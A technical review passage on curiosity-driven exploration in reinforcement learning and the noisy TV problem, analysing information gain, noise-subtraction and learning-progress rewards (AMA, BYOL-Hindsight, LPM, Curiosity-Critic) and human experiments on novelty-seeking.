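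This divergence measures a change of belief about the present state, not about the laws of the environment, so it shares the weakness of the state term that gives an agent ln 6 nats for every throw of a known die. Static can cause this problem only if the latent state encodes it.

The training objective of such a model penalises both errors in reconstructing the image and divergence between the latent posterior and the prior. Encoding a random detail improves the reconstruction but increases the divergence, so the model should encode it only if this lowers the reconstruction penalty by more than it raises the divergence penalty.

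We can calculate the break-even point for a single normally distributed random number with variance σ². Suppose the model's assumed reconstruction error has variance u. If the model leaves the number out, the reconstruction penalty is σ²/(2u). If it encodes the number with squared error D, the penalty falls to D/(2u), but the divergence rises to ½ ln(σ²/D). If σ² is greater than u, the total is smallest at D = u. Otherwise, it is smallest when the model leaves the number out.

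Noise with a variance below u therefore yields no reward, even on the first look. Stronger noise yields ½ ln(σ²/u) nats on every look. With u = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 10 yields about 2.3 nats per number. For a pixel with two possible values, the reward is at most 1 bit per look. If the values are 0 and 255, encoding the pixel is clearly worthwhile, so the agent receives almost the full bit each time, as with Shannon-KSA. If they are 0 and 1, encoding the pixel takes 0.69 nats but improves the reconstruction by at most 0.125 nats, so the model does not encode it.

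A reward of this kind can therefore look immune to noise when the static is faint but fail when it is bright. A small latent state reduces the problem because it has less room for noise, but it also has less room for details that the agent could learn from. This calculation assumes that training finds the best solution, which may not happen with real networks.

### A proof that the reward vanishes

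In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) set out to prove that information gain fades in a noisy environment, which the papers on VIME, MAX and Plan2Explore do not prove. They assume that the next state equals an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere. They also assume that the prior gives some weight to functions arbitrarily close to the true one, and that the data can distinguish the true function from distant alternatives. Under these conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the true function, and Caron and colleagues conclude that the information gain from a transition tends to zero.

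They add that an agent with both intrinsic and external rewards will eventually value its actions as if it had only the external reward. This depends on the intrinsic reward keeping a fixed scale, so it would not follow for a reward like VIME's, which is divided by its own recent size.

One step in the proof is incomplete because it treats beliefs as if they had already shrunk to a single point, where a new percept can't change them and the entropies before and after it cancel. After any finite amount of data, the beliefs still have some width, and for a continuous quantity their entropy tends to minus infinity as they narrow. Both entropies can do this without the difference between them going to zero. For example, an agent might learn a number between 0 and 1 from percepts that each reveal one binary digit. Its beliefs converge on the true number, but every digit still yields 1 bit of information.

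The theorem assumes noise, which rules out this example. For a normal belief with variance P and noise with variance σ², the earlier linear-Gaussian formula gives ½ ln(1 + P/σ²) nats, which tends to zero as P shrinks. The conclusion therefore holds in this standard case, because noise limits how much the agent can learn from a single percept.

Caron and colleagues also give a rate for Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. If the input has d dimensions and the function has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), their bound on the gain falls as n^(−1/(2 + d/s)). With s = 2, reducing the bound to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data for a two-dimensional input and 10¹² times as much for a 20-dimensional one. The actual gain should fall faster, since it is proportional to P, which behaves like the square of a typical error. Even so, knowing that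 the reward eventually vanishes is little help in predicting how long an agent might watch a screen with thousands of pixels.

The theorem also concerns exact Bayesian beliefs. In practice, Caron and colleagues mostly use an ensemble whose members predict both a mean and a variance, and they calculate its information gain in the same way as MAX. The theorem doesn't cover the ensemble's training, so a floor caused by a constant learning rate would not contradict the theorem.

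### Mountain Car with uneven noise

Caron and colleagues tested their measure in Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added noise to the car's motion that was either constant in strength or stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. They first let the car act at random and calculated three possible rewards as the ensemble learned. Expected information gain fell towards zero similarly under both kinds of noise. Prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero, and predictive entropy was higher when the noise varied in strength.

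The agents then planned up to 100 steps ahead, with either information gain or predictive entropy as intrinsic reward. Each agent had 20 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Intrinsic reward | Solved with constant noise | Solved with uneven noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Information gain clearly did better, but attraction to noisy places can explain only a small part of the difference. Constant noise adds the same amount to predictive entropy everywhere, so it shouldn't draw the car to any particular place. Most of the gap appeared even with constant noise, and the entropy-seeking agent had only two fewer successes when the noise was uneven, which could be chance. Caron and colleagues mention that approximation errors can distort predictive entropy even when the noise is constant. A constant bonus can also discourage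 an agent from reaching a goal that ends the episode, as may have happened in the Doom maze.

In a chain of 50 states, Caron and colleagues also compared an ensemble with a Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty much more reliably. Agents using the Gaussian process did only marginally better, which is some reassurance about using ensembles.

### A bonus that depends only on where the agent has been

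Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid training a network to estimate uncertainty. Their method, Random Feature Information Gain (RFIG), turns each state x into a list φ(x) of 1,024 numbers, using cosine functions with random settings. Similar states get similar lists. The bonus approximates the information that a Gaussian process would gain about an unknown function by observing its value at x:

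½ ln(1 + φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x)),

where the matrix A summarises the lists of the states the agent has already counted.

The formula uses the states that the agent has visited but not what happened there. RFIG therefore gives a random action no more reward than a predictable one if both lead to equally familiar states. It behaves like a visit count that also treats similar states as partly visited. With Radji and Maillard's settings, a single state counted n times yields a reward of about ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)). This is 0.35 nats at first and 0.0049 nats after 100 counts. The second value is nearly the same as the information an ideal agent gains from the next toss of a coin after 100 tosses.

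A television showing static is a harder case. Unlike an ordinary visit count, RFIG can't keep giving every new frame the full bonus, because it describes each frame with only 1,024 numbers. A standard inequality for determinants limits the total bonus from k counted frames to roughly 512 ln(1 + k/1,024) nats, so the average bonus per frame tends to zero as k grows, even if the frames have nothing in common.

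Radji and Maillard slow this decline by counting only 6.25% of the states, chosen at random, because the bonus could otherwise fade before the agent had explored enough. After a million frames of static, the agent would have counted 62,500 of them, and the inequality would limit the average bonus to about 0.034 nats, a tenth of its initial value. The method also rescales its bonuses during training, so a fading bonus can still influence the agent, as with VIME.

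Their error bounds limit how far RFIG can differ from the exact Gaussian process. They do not cover the Gaussian process's own errors about the world, so they do not settle how RFIG behaves on noise. They also assume that a stabilising constant in A grows in proportion to the number of observations, but the experiments kept it at 1. With that value, the error bound grows roughly as the square of the number of observations, so it guarantees nothing in a long experiment.

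RFIG was competitive with RND, VIME and a method based on visit counts across control tasks, mazes and simplified Atari games. VIME did best in some robot tasks but performed poorly in others. None of the tasks contained a noisy TV, so RFIG's resistance to static is a prediction from its formula that these experiments did not test.

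## Deep learning experiments: subtracting noise and rewarding progress

An agent that seeks prediction error keeps receiving a reward of σ², the variance of the noise, when it watches static, however well its model learns. Ensemble disagreement removes most of this reward but requires several networks. Other researchers keep a single prediction of the next percept and try to remove σ² from its error, either by estimating the noise and subtracting it or by rewarding the agent only when the error falls.

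### A network that predicts its own error

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, subtract the noise directly. Their "aleatoric mapping agent" (AMA) has a network that predicts both a value f and a variance v for each number x in the next percept. Training minimises

(x − f)²/v + λ ln v,

summed over the numbers. Where the network can't predict x, it can limit its loss by raising v. The second term makes a large v costly, and λ sets the cost. The intrinsic reward is

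(x − f)² − ηv,

also summed, where η is the weight on the predicted variance.

For any given f, the loss is smallest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ. Once the network has learned the mean of a noise source, its average squared error is σ², so v is σ²/λ and the average reward is σ²(1 − η/λ), which is zero when η = λ.

However, the average squared error also includes the model's own error, which more training could remove. If v always matched f's average squared error, the reward would average zero everywhere when η = λ, even where the model still had much to learn. So AMA gives a positive reward on average only where its predicted variance is still too low, which should mostly be in unfamiliar places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates may be unreliable there. A large v also weakens the training signal for f, because the loss divides the squared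 error by v.

The paper reports how AMA performed with different weights in the video game Mario and in MiniGrid, a simple grid world with rooms and doors. In both, one action turned on a noisy TV. The scores are the furthest distance reached in Mario and the number of new states found in MiniGrid. The third column applies the formula above.

| Game | η, λ | Average reward on learned noise | Score without TV | Score with TV |
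|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 2, 0.1 | −19σ² | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2, 1 | −σ² | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1, 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5, 1 | +0.5σ² | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2, 10 | +0.8σ² | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 2, 0.1 | −19σ² | 115 | 107 |
| MiniGrid | 1, 0.1 | −9σ² | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5, 0.1 | −4σ² | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1, 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1, 10 | +0.9σ² | 44 | 3 |

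In Mario, the television lowers the score only where the formula gives a positive reward for noise. In MiniGrid, it also ruins exploration when η = λ = 1, where the average reward for noise should be zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think this happens because MiniGrid observations are mostly empty, which makes the network less likely to predict a large variance. Another possible cause is that they limited rewards to between 0 and 1 in MiniGrid but did not limit them in Mario. If these MiniGrid runs used those limits, negative rewards became zero and could not cancel the positive ones.

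### Fresh images trap RND and ensembles

In the main MiniGrid experiments, the television replaced about half of the observation with random numbers. This made an agent that sought plain prediction error almost stop exploring, but barely affected AMA. In Mario and *Space Invaders*, the extra action filled the whole screen with random photographs, and the agents had only intrinsic rewards. AMA did much better there than agents that used prediction error, ICM, RND or ensemble disagreement.

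The earlier tests of RND had not included a full screen of new images. In both MiniGrid and the video games, RND explored well without the television but poorly with it. The constant supply of new images evidently kept its prediction error high.

Agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement resisted the television in MiniGrid but not in the video games. In Mario, they did considerably worse with uniformly random pixels than with photographs. This fits the earlier estimates that disagreement fades slowly when the noise has high contrast and the networks have many inputs.

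Mavor-Parker and colleagues also studied a natural trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where the player drives through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite. The banks move at random whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, and the dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. An ICM agent repeatedly entered and left the maze while dropping dynamite. Adding AMA's subtraction to ICM's features removed this behaviour. AMA with raw pixels explored well in two of five runs, explored extremely well in two others, and lost interest in exploring in the fifth.

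### Explaining a surprise in hindsight

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, avoid estimating the amount of noise. In their example, an agent bets that a hidden die shows 6 and loses, which it could not have foreseen. If it knows the rules, it can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which fully explains the loss. An agent that didn't know the rules could not explain the loss this way, so the error that remains in hindsight reflects ignorance of the rules, not bad luck.

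Two networks implement this. A generator takes the state, action and outcome and produces a vector z, the hindsight variable. A reconstructor then estimates the outcome from the state, action and z. Its squared error replaces prediction error as the reward.

The generator could copy the outcome into z. The reconstructor's error would then quickly fall to zero, and the agent would have no reason to explore. To prevent this, z has to be statistically independent of the state and action, so it can't contain anything the agent could have predicted from them. The number on the die meets this condition because it doesn't depend on the bet.

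To satisfy the constraint, the generator must sometimes choose at random between explanations. If it always explained a lost bet on 6 with a roll of 1, a 1 would be more common after bets on 6, and z would contain information about the bet. If it picks evenly from 1 to 5 instead, all six numbers are equally likely whatever the bet.

The constraint also allows for noise that the agent controls. Suppose one action rolls a die and another tosses a coin. The variable z can be a random number between 0 and 1, which the reconstructor converts into a face of the die or a side of the coin, depending on the action. A remote-controlled television therefore need not defeat this method, although it defeats ICM.

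A third network, the critic, helps keep the hindsight variables independent of the state and action. It takes a state, an action and a batch of 32 hindsight variables, and is trained to identify which variable belongs to that state and action. The generator is trained to make this impossible. The reward combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for dependence. Jarrett and colleagues prove that this reward can fall to zero even in a random world, if the networks can represent that world.

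They also prove that the reward is at least the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true transition probabilities to the model's, so it shouldn't vanish while the model is still wrong. This second guarantee holds only if the constant that divides the reconstruction error is small enough. When z fully determines one of a finite number of outcomes, the upper limit for this constant is 1/π ≈ 0.32, but the experiments used 1.

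### Results with randomly repeated actions

Jarrett and colleagues created BYOL-Hindsight by adding hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity method that predicts learned features of future observations. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress on intrinsic reward alone, while BYOL-Hindsight discovered most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so hindsight did not reduce useful curiosity.

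With sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight still found about 25% fewer rooms than without them, and its game score fell by about 75%. Jarrett and colleagues point out that repeated actions make it harder to stay alive, which a better curiosity reward can't change. BYOL-Hindsight also did better than BYOL-Explore in most of the ten hardest Atari exploration games, but these results come from one run per game. In *Bank Heist*, the random banks and dynamite disrupted BYOL-Explore but not BYOL-Hindsight.

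In a small maze, blocks that moved at random trapped BYOL-Explore but not RND. Adding random pixels to a quarter of the frames made both explore less well. When the agent could produce these pixels by standing still, BYOL-Explore was trapped immediately and RND did much worse. In all these settings, BYOL-Hindsight explored about as well as it did without noise.

The independence was imperfect in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where some predictable information leaked into z, although z alone predicted the outcome less well than the state and action did. If z is too small to hold all the randomness, some noise remains in the reward, and if it is very large, learning may slow down. Jarrett and colleagues used a z of 256 numbers throughout, without tuning its size.

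### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber's second curious agent of 1991 was rewarded for changes in the estimated reliability of its predictions. These changes could be positive or negative, so the agent lost reward when its model got worse. Schmidhuber also wanted the agent to learn easy things before hard ones, which rewarding prediction error doesn't encourage.

The same paper suggests an alternative reward based on how much each training step changes the model's prediction. Noise pushes the prediction up and down, but these changes average out, so Schmidhuber has another network learn the average change and takes the absolute value only afterwards. Taking absolute values first would reward the agent for noise indefinitely. If the model moves its prediction by a fraction α of each error and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average change at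 the end of training is zero, but the average absolute change is about 0.8ασ.

Measured improvement also depends on which observation the agent uses to measure it. A simple method compares the error on an observation before and after training on that same observation. Suppose a pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the model predicts 0.5 and corrects 1% of each error. If the pixel is 1, the prediction moves to 0.505 and the error on that observation falls from 0.5 to 0.495. If it is 0, the error falls by the same amount. The agent appears to make progress every time, although its predictions are getting no better. In this model, one-step progress is always 1% of the prediction error, whether the observation is noise or learnable.

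The agent can avoid this problem by measuring the model's error on each observation before training on it. Once the model has learned the mean of the noise, its expected error on new data stays the same, so the measured progress averages zero.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do this in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error before training on that observation. A second network, the error model, uses the recorded errors to estimate how large the previous version's error would have been in the same situation. The reward is

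estimated old log error − actual new log error.

Because of the logarithm, the reward doesn't depend on the screen's contrast. If the model's own error is b and the noise variance is σ², removing b gives a reward of ln[(σ² + b)/σ²], or roughly b/σ² when b is small. Multiplying all pixel values by 255 leaves this ratio unchanged. Information gain is also unaffected by this scaling, but the basic reward for ensemble disagreement is not. However, in a world without noise, every halving of the error gives the same reward of 0.69, so the agent may keep improving predictions that are already nearly perfect.

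Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. Their theorem assumes that the log probability of the data equals −c times the log of the mean squared error, plus a constant. Take the prior-weighted average of the log error over all hypotheses, minus the log error of the hypothesis that fits the data best. This difference is at least the information gain divided by c, and under a further condition, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

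But despite the lower bound, the relationship isn't monotone. With c = 1 and two equally likely hypotheses, one of which has a quarter of the other's squared error, the reward is 0.69 and the information gain is 0.19 nats. If the agent is instead already 90% sure of the better hypothesis, and that hypothesis's error is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times smaller than the other's, the reward rises to 1 while the information gain falls to 0.11 nats.

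The theorem also describes a somewhat different reward from the one the agent receives. The theorem's reward measures error on the data the model was fitted to, so even pure noise earns a positive reward. The algorithm measures error on new observations, where noise earns zero reward on average. This difference favours the algorithm, but it means the theorem doesn't explain why LPM resists noise.

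A second theorem is meant to show that LPM needs the error model. Hou and colleagues point out that directly comparing two models can give a negative value even when information gain is positive. But a reinforcement learner averages its rewards over many visits. Running the old and new models on the same fresh observation would also cancel much of the random variation that the error model leaves in the reward. The error model may still be useful because it means the agent doesn't have to keep and run the old network.

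### LPM against its rivals

Hou and colleagues first repeated the handwritten-digit test from the ensemble experiments. LPM's rewards for the predictable and the random digits were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and were higher for one kind of transition than the other along the way. EDT, which rewards observations that seem many steps away from those in the agent's memory, kept giving more reward for the random digits.

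In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, LPM visited an average of 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up random photographs, the best result in each case. Without noise, EDT led with 1,276, and LPM visited about 1,269, judging from its reported overall average. LPM visited more states with the noisy wall than without noise, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance or the details of the maze.

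A clearer comparison comes from a version of Mountain Car with an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of possible states visited, averaged over five runs. EME is another method that rewards an observation's distance from earlier ones.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
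| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| ICM | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

LPM's score fell the least when noise was added, but it ranked only fifth without noise. Its six-point lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain. If the spreads are standard deviations between runs, the lead has a standard error of about seven points. AMA did badly even without noise, but its behaviour depends so much on η and λ that other settings might have given a different result.

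On Atari, LPM did best in four of six comparisons (three games, each with and without noise). When the idle action showed random photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *UpNDown*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms Pac-Man*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Together, these experiments are good evidence that rewarding progress can work with images and with noise that the agent controls, but they don't show that LPM is the best choice in an environment with little noise.

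### A critic that learns the noise floor

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from the improvement in a model's predictions of everything the agent has seen, not only its latest observation, because a network can get worse at old predictions while it learns new ones. When these improvements are added up over training, the intermediate errors on each observation cancel, leaving the error when the agent first saw it minus the error at the end. The reward for an observation should therefore be its current error minus its final error.

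The agent doesn't know the final error, so Curiosity-Critic estimates it with a small network called the critic. Rewarding plain prediction error amounts to assuming that the final error is zero, while rewarding one-step progress amounts to assuming that it equals the error right after one training step. Curiosity-Critic also trains the critic on that error, but the critic can combine what it learns from many visits and from similar places.

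Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while cells in the right half showed new random pixels at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and how much time the agent spent there late in training.

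| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate per cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
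| Known noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The two versions of RND differ only in their input. The version that receives the random pixels is almost completely trapped, while the one that receives the position avoids the trap because it works like a visit count.

Resistance to noise can't fully explain the ranking, though. Bhaskara and Wang blame the poor result for visit counts on time spent in noisy cells, but the random agent spent more time there and learned far better. The order of visits may have mattered, since the network trained on one observation at a time and could forget earlier ones. The random agent also did well partly because no walls separated it from the learnable half.

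The critic is trained to estimate the model's error after one more step of training, rather than the final error that the derivation calls for. For a learnable cell, its estimate therefore rises at first with the model's large error. A critic that tracked this target perfectly would give the same average reward as one-step progress. Curiosity-Critic's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the critic's delay in following the model or its ability to generalise between cells.

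### The cost of clipping at zero

On noise whose mean the model has learned, a reward with the noise subtracted should average zero, but individual rewards fluctuate. Some designers set negative rewards to zero, which is called clipping. If the fluctuations are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average after clipping is

s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s.

Clipping thus turns a fair bet into a steady payment for watching noise.

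The amount of reward depends on how the pixels vary. For a single normally distributed number, AMA's reward with η = λ = 1 averages 0.48σ² after clipping, nearly half of what plain prediction error would give. For the average over 784 independent pixels, the fluctuations largely cancel and the reward is only about 0.02σ². A television showing photographs should give more reward than one showing static, because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together and their errors cancel less.

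*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) shows that signed rewards can't add up without limit if an agent measures all progress as changes in error on a fixed set of test data. The intermediate errors cancel, so the total is the first error minus the last. It can't exceed the first error minus the lowest possible one, however long the agent trains. The paper proves this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Because the test data are finite, the measured total may exceed the true improvement, but by no more than twice the largest difference between measured and true error.

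Clipping removes this limit because the agent receives a reward for every improvement and no penalty when the model gets worse. If progress fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the clipped rewards add up to about 400 over 100,000 steps.

The methods differ in whether they clip negative rewards. Schmidhuber's original method and LPM keep them, though LPM's reward is zero until the agent has recorded enough errors. BYOL-Hindsight's reward is a squared reconstruction error, so it can't be negative. AMA clips in MiniGrid but not in Mario or *Space Invaders*. With its main MiniGrid settings, η = 1 and λ = 0.1, AMA subtracts ten times the noise variance. The squared error for uniformly distributed noise is at most three times the variance, so every reward from this noise should be negative and clipping should do no harm.

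Bhaskara and Wang set negative values of both Curiosity-Critic and one-step progress to zero, arguing that they are temporary estimation errors. This clipping can turn random fluctuations in error into reward, but their test could hardly reveal the problem. Once the model predicts 0.5 for every random pixel, each prediction is off by exactly 0.5 whatever the pixel's value, so the total error is always 7.07. With normally distributed pixels of the same variance, the total error would fluctuate by about 0.35, and clipping would produce an average reward of about 0.14 per step. This is small compared with the early rewards for learnable cells, but it wouldn't fade, and the method divides rewards by their recent variation, which could magnify it once the larger rewards have faded.

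### Slow learning that looks like noise

An agent may also make the opposite mistake of leaving a source it could have learned. LPM's log error on 784 pixels of normal noise fluctuates by about 0.05 between observations. If a source looks noisy but is learnable, and its log error falls by 0.01 per observation, the average progress exceeds two standard errors after about 100 observations. If the log error falls by only 0.001 per observation, this takes about 10,000 observations. The error would by then have shrunk by a factor of 22,000, so the agent could not detect the progress until long after most of the learning was over.

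An agent rewarded for learning progress can leave something learnable before it makes any progress. Suppose a screen repeats the same 1,000 frames of static, and the model could memorise them. The model's error doesn't fall during the first cycle, so an agent that leaves after 500 frames never discovers the repetition. KL-KSA could avoid this if its model class included repeating screens, because each frame would rule out many possible sequences. Expected information gain depends on what future data could teach the agent, whereas learning progress measures only what the model has already learned.

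Subtracting the noise can cause the same problem. AMA's predicted variance and Curiosity-Critic's noise estimate both include errors that the model hasn't yet learned to avoid. BYOL-Hindsight may also put such errors into z if the critic can't link them to the state or action. Jarrett and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, since a weak model's errors could otherwise trap the agent. Bhaskara and Wang likewise argue that an agent should focus on what its own network can learn in practice. That is sensible only if the network wouldn't learn the rest with more time.

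An agent also corrects an underestimate of the noise more easily than an overestimate. Bhaskara and Wang note that if their critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and collects data that correct the estimate. If the critic overestimates the noise, the reward is low and the agent has no reason to return. In their experiment, 30% of the actions were random, which occasionally brought the agent back.

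An agent could also use its experience of similar situations to predict where it will make progress. Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a world in which red boxes contain learnable patterns and blue boxes contain white noise. The agent's controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. This helps with boxes the agent has never opened, but would also lead it to ignore a blue box that happened to contain a pattern.

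## Experiments on people

Researchers have long assumed that people are not prone to the noisy TV problem, since a person soon tires of static. If so, human curiosity would work more like information gain than prediction error. The results of two experiments seem to conflict. In one, people kept returning to a region of random images. In the other, where viewers looked matched changes in belief more closely than it matched entropy.

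### Fifty random images and three prizes

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (PNAS, September 25, 2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues built a version of the noisy TV for people. They recruited 63 participants through advertisements at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each participant moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three grey disks below the current image.

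Six of the images formed a path to a prize. At each of these, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two trap images, which led only back to the start of the path. The third disk usually did nothing, but at the fourth image it led to one of 50 further images, chosen at random. At each of those 50, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the remaining disk, always in the same position, led back to the path. None of the 50 images held a prize. To make sure everyone saw these images, the researchers gave the random outcome to whichever disk a participant clicked first at the fourth image.

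Participants had to find a prize five times. The instructions described three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and left open whether the network was random. Each participant found the same prize every time, because the last step of the path led to the other two with a probability of only about 1 in 100 million. Of the 57 people in the final analysis, 21 found the 2-franc prize, 19 the 3-franc prize and 17 the 4-franc prize. After the first round, the 2-franc group had good reason to look for a better prize, unlike the 4-franc group.

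### What each measure predicts

The study compares surprise, information gain and novelty, three of the intrinsic rewards from the simulations of Gruaz and colleagues. It calculates novelty as the negative logarithm of how often the agent has seen the image, regardless of what led to it.

Once an agent knows the network, a click on the path yields no surprise, while a click that leads to one of 50 random images yields about ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats every time. Information gain fades for both clicks. Novelty also fades, but slowly, because the agent's visits to the random region are spread over 50 images. Suppose an agent has made 200 moves, half in the region and half among the other eight images. It has seen each random image about twice and each of the others 12 or 13 times, so by the study's formula a random image has about 1.5 nats more novelty. All the images become equally familiar only if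 the agent spends 86% of its time in the region, which contains 50 of the 58 images.

The researchers checked these predictions by simulating 500 agents of each kind, all with perfect memory and no interest in the prizes. They report the following results in their supplement.

| Agent seeks | Median clicks to the first prize | Time in the random region in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Falls |
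| Novelty | 68 | Rises |
| Surprise | 74 | Rises; more than half of the agents fail to leave within 3,000 clicks by the fifth round |
| Nothing (random clicks) | 236 | Stays low |

Novelty-seeking agents are attracted by the number of images, not by their randomness. The much smaller random room of Gruaz and colleagues did not trap them. A region of 50 images with perfectly predictable connections should therefore also attract a novelty seeker. The experiment had no such region, so it can't distinguish a preference for randomness from a preference for new images.

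### What the participants did

During the first round, before anyone had found a prize, participants learned to avoid the traps and moved towards the random region. In the second half of the round, they spent about 14 percentage points less of their time in the traps than in the first half, and about 14 points more in the random region.

In the later rounds, people with less valuable prizes searched for longer and spent more time in the random region. Both correlations with the prize's value were about −0.5. This makes sense for people who hope to find a better prize. But some members of the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, although they already had the best prize and knew how to reach it.

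The 2-franc group showed no sign of losing interest between the second round and the fifth. The average correlation between round number and search length was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.37. For the simulated agents that sought information gain, it was about −0.6. The evidence for a completely flat trend is weaker, since the data were only 3.7 times as probable under no trend as under some trend.

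The 2-franc group also may not have searched for too long. A participant jumping at random would need about 220 jumps on average to see all 50 images, and the median round lasted fewer than 100 clicks. Many participants may therefore still have had unseen images in the later rounds, and as far as they knew, any of these could have been next to a better prize. In a longer experiment, they might eventually have given up.

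Confusion doesn't explain the visits. Afterwards, the 57 participants received some of the images on paper and drew the connections between them, and 30 drew the whole path correctly. The sheet also included one of the 50 random images, and 28% of participants correctly linked it to the fourth image on the path. Half of these people had never experienced that transition, so they had apparently understood that the random images all worked the same way.

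The published results may understate the attraction of the region. The researchers excluded two people who did not finish and four who made more than three times their group's average number of clicks. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. The researchers interpreted the high click counts as inattention, but someone stuck on the random images would also have made a very large number of clicks.

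### Fitting models to the choices

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to find out which reward best explained the clicks. Each model learns the monetary value of every click, using both planning and habit. Three of the models also learn its value as a source of novelty, surprise or information gain, and choose according to a weighted sum of the two values. The weights could differ between the first round and the later ones, and between the three groups. The fourth model has no intrinsic reward and explores only because its initial estimates of monetary value are optimistic. The first three models have 27 adjustable parameters each, and the fourth has 19.

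The researchers fitted each model to the choices of two thirds of the participants, then calculated how probable it made the choices of the rest. They did this three times, testing on a different third each time. This guards against favoring a model that fits well only because it is flexible. Novelty best explained the choices of most participants, with information gain second, and novelty also came first within each of the three groups. When the researchers applied the same comparison to artificial data from each model, it always identified the model that had produced the data.

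The evidence against information gain is more convincing because the models could forget. Each time a model repeats a click, it can discount its earlier experience of that click. If it keeps 90% each time, its count for the click never exceeds 10, and the information gain from a random click never reaches zero. Neural networks that train with a constant learning rate have the same weakness. With forgetting, a model driven by information gain could have kept returning to the region as the participants did. The fitting procedure could have chosen such a model, but novelty still explained the choices better.

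The novelty model correctly predicted just over 40% of clicks in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of this improvement probably came from people following a path they now knew. The researchers also simulated each fitted model and compared 43 statistics of its behaviour with those of the participants. The novelty model matched the participants best overall, though the models based on surprise and information gain approximately reproduced several of the main patterns.

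The searches of an agent driven only by novelty get longer from round to round, unlike those of the participants. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, show that the fitted model, in which novelty competes with money, reproduces the flat trend of the 2-franc group. The PNAS paper describes this agreement as confirmation after the fact, not a prediction, because the researchers had fitted the model to the same kind of data.

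They also call their models tools for summarising thousands of clicks, and do not claim that novelty seeking is the true mental process. The comparison can only rank the four models it includes. None of them combines novelty with information gain, although such combinations did well in the simulations of Gruaz and colleagues, and none uses a squared measure. Someone who reasoned explicitly about where a 4-franc prize might be hidden would also favour images they had rarely seen, and could look much like a novelty seeker.

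### Why a good description of people may be a poor design

If people do seek novelty, they may do so because it is easy to compute. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, point out that novelty requires only a count of how often each state has occurred, whereas information gain requires a model of how the states connect. In this network, computing novelty takes 61 counts, while computing information gain takes estimates of the results of 174 different clicks. The simpler computation might justify some distraction by noise.

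This argument is plausible for a person with limited memory, but it doesn't fit the study's own model very well. The fitted novelty seeker also estimates the results of all 174 clicks, because it needs those estimates to plan a route to novel images. It saves effort only in calculating the reward.

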